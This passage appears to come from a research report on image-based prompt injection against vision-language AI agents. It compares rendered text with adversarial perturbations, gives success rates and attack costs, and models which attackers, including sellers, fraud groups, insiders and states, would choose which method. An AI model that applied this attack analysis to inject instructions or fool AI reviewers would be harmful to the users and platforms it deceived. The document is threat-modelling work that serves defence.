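| 1.2 billion | 0% | None |

The last row applies to perturbations, which text searches cannot detect. When s is zero, a search will always find nothing, no matter how many attacks exist, so even searching the entire web would set no upper limit on their number. The same is true of instructions that appear only as letters in a picture.

Khodayari and colleagues found text injections on about 8 pages per million. To show that perturbed images are rarer than that, researchers would need to inspect at least 750,000 images with a detector that catches half of the perturbed ones, and find none. Inspecting that many is manageable, but they would first have to measure what share the detector catches, for instance by planting perturbed images in the sample. A detector that catches half of the perturbations with a budget of 16 might catch far fewer with a budget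 of 4.

The formula also assumes that each image is an independent check, but web pages are rarely independent of each other. The injections in Common Crawl appeared on an average of 34 pages per host. Suppose a million images come from 20,000 sites, and each site uses the same attack on all of its images or on none. The detector then catches all of a site's attacks or misses them all, so the sample amounts to only 20,000 checks. With s at 0.5, the bound is 300 per million sites.

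### How people fooled older image filters

Since the searches for prompt injections did not examine pictures, earlier cases of people evading image filters may be a better guide. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting advertisements in images because email filters checked only text. Filter makers responded by adding OCR, and spammers then distorted the letters or placed them on noisy backgrounds. The spammers used rendered text to get words past a machine to a human reader. Prompt injection has the opposite aim, but the spammers' distorted letters resemble the skewed ones that DeepKeep used to defeat OCR scanners.

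*Stealthy Porn*, a 2019 study by Kan Yuan, Di Tang and colleagues, examined pictures that advertisers of illegal pornography had altered to get past automated filters. The researchers found more than 4,000 such pictures among about four million images collected from social media. This is the closest parallel to a perturbation attack because the advertisers altered pixels to defeat a filter, but the noise and distortions they added were plainly visible, though the content remained recognisable. The search focused on visibly obscured pictures, so it may have missed subtler changes.

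Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). In one case study, they looked at phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, which used machine learning to judge pages by appearance. The phishers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

These examples show that people alter pictures to fool image classifiers, and have often succeeded without any optimisation. The examples are weaker evidence about vision-language models, because blurring a logo can stop a classifier from recognising it but can't make an assistant send an email. They are most relevant to attackers who want a false verdict from an AI reviewer, since simple distortions might work for them too.

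### Perturbations that people do use

Some artists already publish images with computed, barely noticeable perturbations. Researchers at the University of Chicago created Glaze and Nightshade for artists who don't want AI companies to train image generators on their work. Glaze alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong artistic style. Nightshade aims to corrupt what the model learns about the subject, so that a request for one thing produces an image of another.

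Both tools work by misleading an encoder, as do the transfer attacks on closed models. The artist doesn't need to understand gradients, because the program does the calculation. Criminals with a similar tool would therefore not need that skill to use perturbations either.

Glaze and Nightshade target the training of image generators, not an assistant reading a picture for a user, so they are not prompt injection. They do make prompt injection harder to find, because a detector that looked for computed noise would also flag protected artworks, just as a search for injection phrases flags security tutorials. Researchers would have to show that a perturbation was meant to manipulate an assistant, which is difficult because the noise contains no readable words that would reveal its purpose.

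### How much the absence of cases proves

The searches of Common Crawl provide no evidence for or against the use of perturbations, but the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence against it. If perturbed images had led to a series of thefts or the publication of a lot of banned material, some victims would probably have noticed the damage, even if they couldn't explain it.

Incident reports are an unreliable way to find attacks. Researchers have found thousands of text injections that anyone can read in a page's code, but the incident reports don't identify a single deployed agent that obeyed one. Someone investigating an unwanted tool call could search the agent's records for a suspicious sentence, but a perturbed photograph would leave none, so the investigator might blame an ordinary model error.

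A made-up example shows how much this should change a person's mind. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that criminals have used perturbations against AI assistants, and that researchers would have documented such use 30% of the time. After learning that there are no documented cases, the person should lower the estimate to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

If researchers would have documented such use 90% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 2%. The first assumption seems closer to the truth, since the large searches did not examine pictures. People evading image filters for spam, pornography and phishing have managed with simpler methods, which is another reason to expect few perturbation attacks.

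Evidence from real use does little to distinguish the two image-based methods. There is one documented attempt using rendered text, which appeared in a canvas on a scam page, and none using perturbations. By comparison, people have typed thousands of instructions directly into the code of web pages, where many AI systems will read them without any image.

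## Which attackers would choose which method

The large web searches could not have detected perturbations, so any forecast of who might use them has to start from attackers' incentives. Some researchers argue that hardly any real attacker needs an invisible change, while others argue that invisibility makes perturbations a more realistic threat than rendered text.

### The case against invisible changes

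In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found more than fifty papers on defending image classifiers in which the attacker receives an ordinary picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey this rule, but found no compelling example.

Attackers differ in what they need to preserve in an image. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with odd cropping. A spammer's image has to carry the advertisement. A thief using a fake face to unlock a stolen phone doesn't have to preserve anything. All three can alter the image in ways that anyone would notice.

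Another argument is that attackers would prefer the easier method. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern to put on it, but this takes expertise, and the pattern may not transfer to the cars' model. The attacker could instead knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

One of their examples closely resembles prompt injection. A recording that orders a voice assistant to unlock a door needs to sound innocent only if someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. Similarly, an instruction in an image needs no disguise if only an unattended agent will see it.

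Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and may last longer before anyone detects it. They call these benefits rather than requirements, but an attacker choosing between two methods will consider benefits too.

### The case for deniability

Wu and colleagues base their argument on a perturbed photograph being harder to detect than added text and easier to deny. Both benefits matter to the seller they describe, because the site can close the seller's account.

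In the researchers' own tests, when the seller typed an instruction into the listing, the GPT-4o agent achieved the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks, compared with 31% and 19% for the two perturbation attacks on captions. When the agent read the screenshot without captions, the perturbed photograph worked in only 10% of tasks. The seller in the image tests could not edit the listing's text, although a real seller can. The researchers also did not test text rendered in the photograph, which Li and colleagues later found worked better than the perturbation.

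The transferred perturbation also did worse under conditions common on shopping pages. In a simulated test, it succeeded 55% of the time when the image was large relative to the screenshot and no other text described the product. With a much smaller image and text that described the original picture, it succeeded 13% of the time.

An even simpler option for a dishonest seller is to type the wrong colour or capacity into the description. This fools people as well as agents, but it also gives customers clear grounds for a complaint.

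### A simple model of the choice

Whether stealth is worth a lower success rate depends on the numbers. A simple model of an attacker's expected profit is

profit = s × u × G − c

where s is the chance that the attack succeeds if nobody notices it, u is the chance that nobody notices it in time to stop it, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost. If both methods have the same cost and the same gain, rendered text is the better choice when

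s(text) × u(text) > s(perturbation) × u(perturbation)

In tests by Chen and colleagues, rendered text triggered the exact tool call on Gemini 3.1 Pro 85% of the time, and the best perturbation attack did so 10% of the time. Even if nobody ever noticed the perturbation, text would be the better choice unless people or filters caught it more than about 88% of the time (1 − 0.10 / 0.85).

The 85% success rate is for an attacker who could practise on the target. The table shows the same calculation with the study's other success rates, keeping the perturbation at 10%.

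| Rendered text on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success rate | How often text must be caught before the perturbation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Refined against the target | 85% | 88% |
| Ready-made library, no refinement | 75% | 87% |
| Refined for a different document and question | 56% | 82% |
| Refined only on Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 74% |
| One ready-made wording | 32% | 69% |
| Refined text against filtered OCR with a warning | 16% | 38% |
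| Refined text against labelled OCR | 5% | Never, because the perturbation is already ahead |

The calculation favours perturbations in two ways. First, the 10% comes from CoTTA, which also uses faint letters, while the two attacks that used only perturbations scored 0%. Second, the calculation assumes perfect stealth, which is unrealistic, since participants in Zhao and colleagues' study spotted 42% of perturbed images at a common budget. If a perturbation goes unnoticed only 58% of the time, it is the better choice only when text refined against the target is caught more than 93% of the time.

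CoTTA triggered none of the tool calls in 100 attempts each on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its true success rate could be as high as about 3%, since 100 failures don't rule out a rate that low. Even at 3%, rendered text, with its 47% success rate, would be the better choice unless it was caught about 94% of the time.

The model leaves out punishment, which is central to the argument about deniability. Let L be what the attacker loses when someone notices the attack, such as a seller's account or an employee's job. The expected profit becomes

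profit = s × u × G − (1 − u) × L − c

If text is caught half of the time and the perturbation never is, then with the rates for Gemini and equal costs, the perturbation pays better once L exceeds 0.65 × G. A seller who stands to gain $100 from the attack and to lose an account worth $1,000 should therefore choose the perturbation over text. With text, this seller would lose money on average, so doing nothing would also be better than using text. If text is caught only 10% of the time, L would have to exceed 6.65 × G for the perturbation to pay better.

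An attack can also succeed more than once while it stays online. If the same number of agents see the image each day, a perturbation that works 10% of the time must stay up 8.5 times as long as text that works 85% of the time to fool as many agents. For example, it would need 85 days to match text that stays up for ten.

### What the two attacks cost

Chen and colleagues describe the cost of up to 1,600 queries per image as substantial, which it is for a researcher who attacks hundreds of images, but an attacker may need only one. Google charges $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so 1,600 queries with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each would cost $3.20 + $9.60 = $12.80. Reasoning tokens are also billed as output, so at 2,000 output tokens per query the total would be about $42.

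The attacker also pays for the model that writes the wordings and scores the replies. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens according to Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026). If each candidate needs one call to write it and one to score it, and each call uses 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the 3,200 calls cost $48, which brings the total to about $61. A newer model might be slightly cheaper. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse stored input on Claude Opus 5.5, one-twentieth of the normal input rate, so the normal rate must be $4. But some models refuse to write injections, and the researchers chose Opus 4.6 as the best of those that did not.

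Most successful attacks end early, but the attacker also pays for the failures. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, successful attacks took 9.5 rounds on average. If every failed attack ran for all 50 rounds, the average over all attempts is

0.85 × 9.5 + 0.15 × 50 = 15.6 rounds

That is 18.3 rounds, or about $22, per working image. Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to attack, averaging 20.2 rounds per success with a 53% failure rate. An image that works on it would cost about $116, assuming Opus 4.7 is priced like Opus 4.6.

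Perturbations can be cheap to compute. At an assumed $2 an hour for a rented graphics card, PRAF-Attack's 109 seconds per picture would cost 6 cents, and the 12 hours that Bailey and colleagues needed for some images would cost $24. The larger expense is the expertise to choose surrogate models, get the software running and work out why an image fails.

Suppose this takes a skilled person 40 hours at $50 an hour, or $2,000, while setting up the text attack takes eight, or $400. For a single use on Gemini, a perturbation that is never noticed would break even at a gain of $2,000 / 0.10 = $20,000. Text that is caught half the time would break even at ($400 + $61) / 0.425, or about $1,100. The hours are guesses, but they show why a one-off attacker would have little reason to choose perturbations. A group that reuses the same software on thousands of pictures could almost ignore the setup cost.

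Shared tools make both methods easier to use. Chen and colleagues built a library of 32 wordings, and their paper prints some examples. Trying all 32 on Gemini would cost about 26 cents. Wu and colleagues released the code for their attacks, which spares a seller much of the programming. Google expects prompt injection to spread partly because attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents.

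Coding assistants probably help attackers who use perturbations more than those who use rendered text, because expertise accounts for more of a perturbation's cost. If an assistant cut the $2,000 to $400, the perturbation would break even at $4,000 instead of $20,000. But cheaper code doesn't make a perturbation more likely to work on a closed model.

### Five kinds of attacker

The table applies the model to five kinds of attacker. The entries for insiders, rivals and states are conjecture, because no published case shows any of them using either kind of image.

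| Attacker | Access | Tolerance of exposure | Likely method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-ranking manipulators and pranksters | Their own web pages | High | Typed text | Strong |
| Marketplace sellers and job applicants | One listing or document | Low to moderate | Typed or faint text | Some for typed text, laboratory tests for images |
| Fraud groups | Accounts and pages they can replace | High | Text for payments, perhaps altered pictures to fool reviewers | Some for text, conjecture for perturbations |
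| Insiders and rivals | Knowledge of the model, sometimes its weights | Low | Perturbations, if the model is open-weight | Conjecture |
| States | Possibly stolen weights | Depends on the operation | Either | Conjecture |

Search-ranking manipulators and pranksters have little to lose and can type instructions straight into their pages. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 instructions that promoted content or products, 542 that told AI systems to cite a particular source and 346 that tried to insert links. Google found one elaborate ranking prompt that seemed to come from automated marketing software, so some of this manipulation may already cost almost nothing per page. Khodayari and colleagues also found 157 instructions that tried to run commands, such as deleting files or database tables. Such a prankster would have a reason to use rendered text only if agents read pages mainly through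 screenshots.

Marketplace sellers and job applicants control only a small part of what the model reads, and may lose an account or a job offer if caught. In the Common Crawl sample, Khodayari and colleagues attribute 2,124 injections, or 17.6%, to people who had posted content such as job advertisements or marketplace listings on someone else's platform. So people with this limited access do plant instructions, though the figure covers many purposes besides selling.

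A seller who only wants an agent to report the wrong colour faces a closer choice between the two methods than one who wants a tool call. In Li and colleagues' test, rendered text achieved this 42% of the time and a perturbation 14%. Ignoring any punishment for being caught, a perturbation would be the better choice only if text were caught more than two-thirds of the time. The most plausible user of a perturbation in this group is an established seller on a site known to use an open-weight captioner, but that is conjecture. A job applicant has less reason to use one, because noise would probably show on a mostly white résumé, and it is hard to see what image a perturbation could imitate to make a model rate the candidate highly.

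Fraud groups need the agent to send a particular amount to a particular account, which requires exact text. The payment and donation requests that Forcepoint found on web pages fit this pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another widespread instruction may have been a test of which AI systems obey. Forcepoint's researchers see the shared templates as a sign of organised tools, but neither they nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

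Such groups also experiment. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42 identified 22 ways of constructing the instructions it found on live websites. A group that already tries this many techniques might add perturbations if AI reviewers started judging advertisements mainly by their images. This is also conjecture, and the group would probably try visible blurring and noise first.

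For an insider or rival who knows the deployed model, the result of the choice model can reverse, making a perturbation the better choice than text. If the product runs an open-weight model, the attacker can compute the perturbation directly on that model. Bailey and colleagues reached a 94% success rate with such access. At that rate, a perturbation that is never noticed would beat text with an 85% success rate, even if the text also went unnoticed. The two rates come from different models and goals, so this comparison is only an illustration.

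An employee who can edit the product's instructions can sabotage it much more easily that way than with a perturbation. Perturbations are more likely to be used by someone who knows how the system works but cannot change it, such as a former contractor or a rival who has worked out which open-weight model a competitor uses. Both might be sued if caught, so they would value deniability.

**States.** The cost of computing and expertise hardly matters to a government, so its choice depends mainly on the chance of success and the consequences of exposure. A spy agency might want an attack that leaves no readable sentence for investigators to find. It could also develop methods that transfer better than the published ones, so the failures in the literature are weaker evidence of a state's limits than of a scammer's. But text is still the easier way to make a closed model take a precise action.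 Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues attribute any of the instructions they found to a government.

### What would tip the choice towards perturbations

If more products use open-weight models, more attackers will be able to compute perturbations directly on their targets. This includes products whose main model is closed. Wu and colleagues point out that the software that prepares this model's input often runs on the user's device, where it is likely to be open-weight. If that software captions images, a false caption can also mislead other parts of an agent. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 36% when a false caption also reached a component that reviewed the agent's work, and to 38% when it reached one that scored possible actions.

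The same researchers reduced the captioner attack's success to almost zero by having the closed model caption each picture separately and replace any caption that didn't match its own. But 70% of the web pages in their tests had more than ten images, so a company using this defence would pay for many extra queries. The attacker could also switch to a perturbation that transfers to the closed model.

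If closed models used public vision encoders, or close copies of them, feature-matching attacks would probably transfer more often and need smaller changes to the image. This would mainly help attackers who want the model to describe an image falsely. It may not make tool calls much easier to trigger, since Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images rarely transferred even between models with the same encoder.

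**Routine OCR filtering.** OCR defences lower the success rate of rendered text, and in the table above, rendered text succeeds less often than the perturbation when labelled OCR is used. That comparison assumes the perturbation would still succeed 10% of the time, which Chen and colleagues did not test. OCR might pick up CoTTA's faint letters, and an attacker who uses rendered text could adapt to the filter. Even if the 10% figure is right, both methods would be weak, and an attacker might type the instruction into a page or email instead.

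Human review of images makes rendered text more likely to be noticed. Reviewers would have to be very thorough to make perturbations the better choice for an attacker seeking tool calls. For a seller who wants a false colour reported, perturbations become the better choice once reviewers catch two-thirds of written instructions, and a marketplace that inspects product photographs might catch that many. The threshold would be higher if reviewers also caught some perturbations.

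An attacker who stole the weights of a closed model could attack it as directly as an open-weight one. The success rate of perturbations could then rise from almost nothing to the levels in the full-access experiments. This advantage might be temporary, because a perturbation made with the stolen weights could stop working when the company updates its model.
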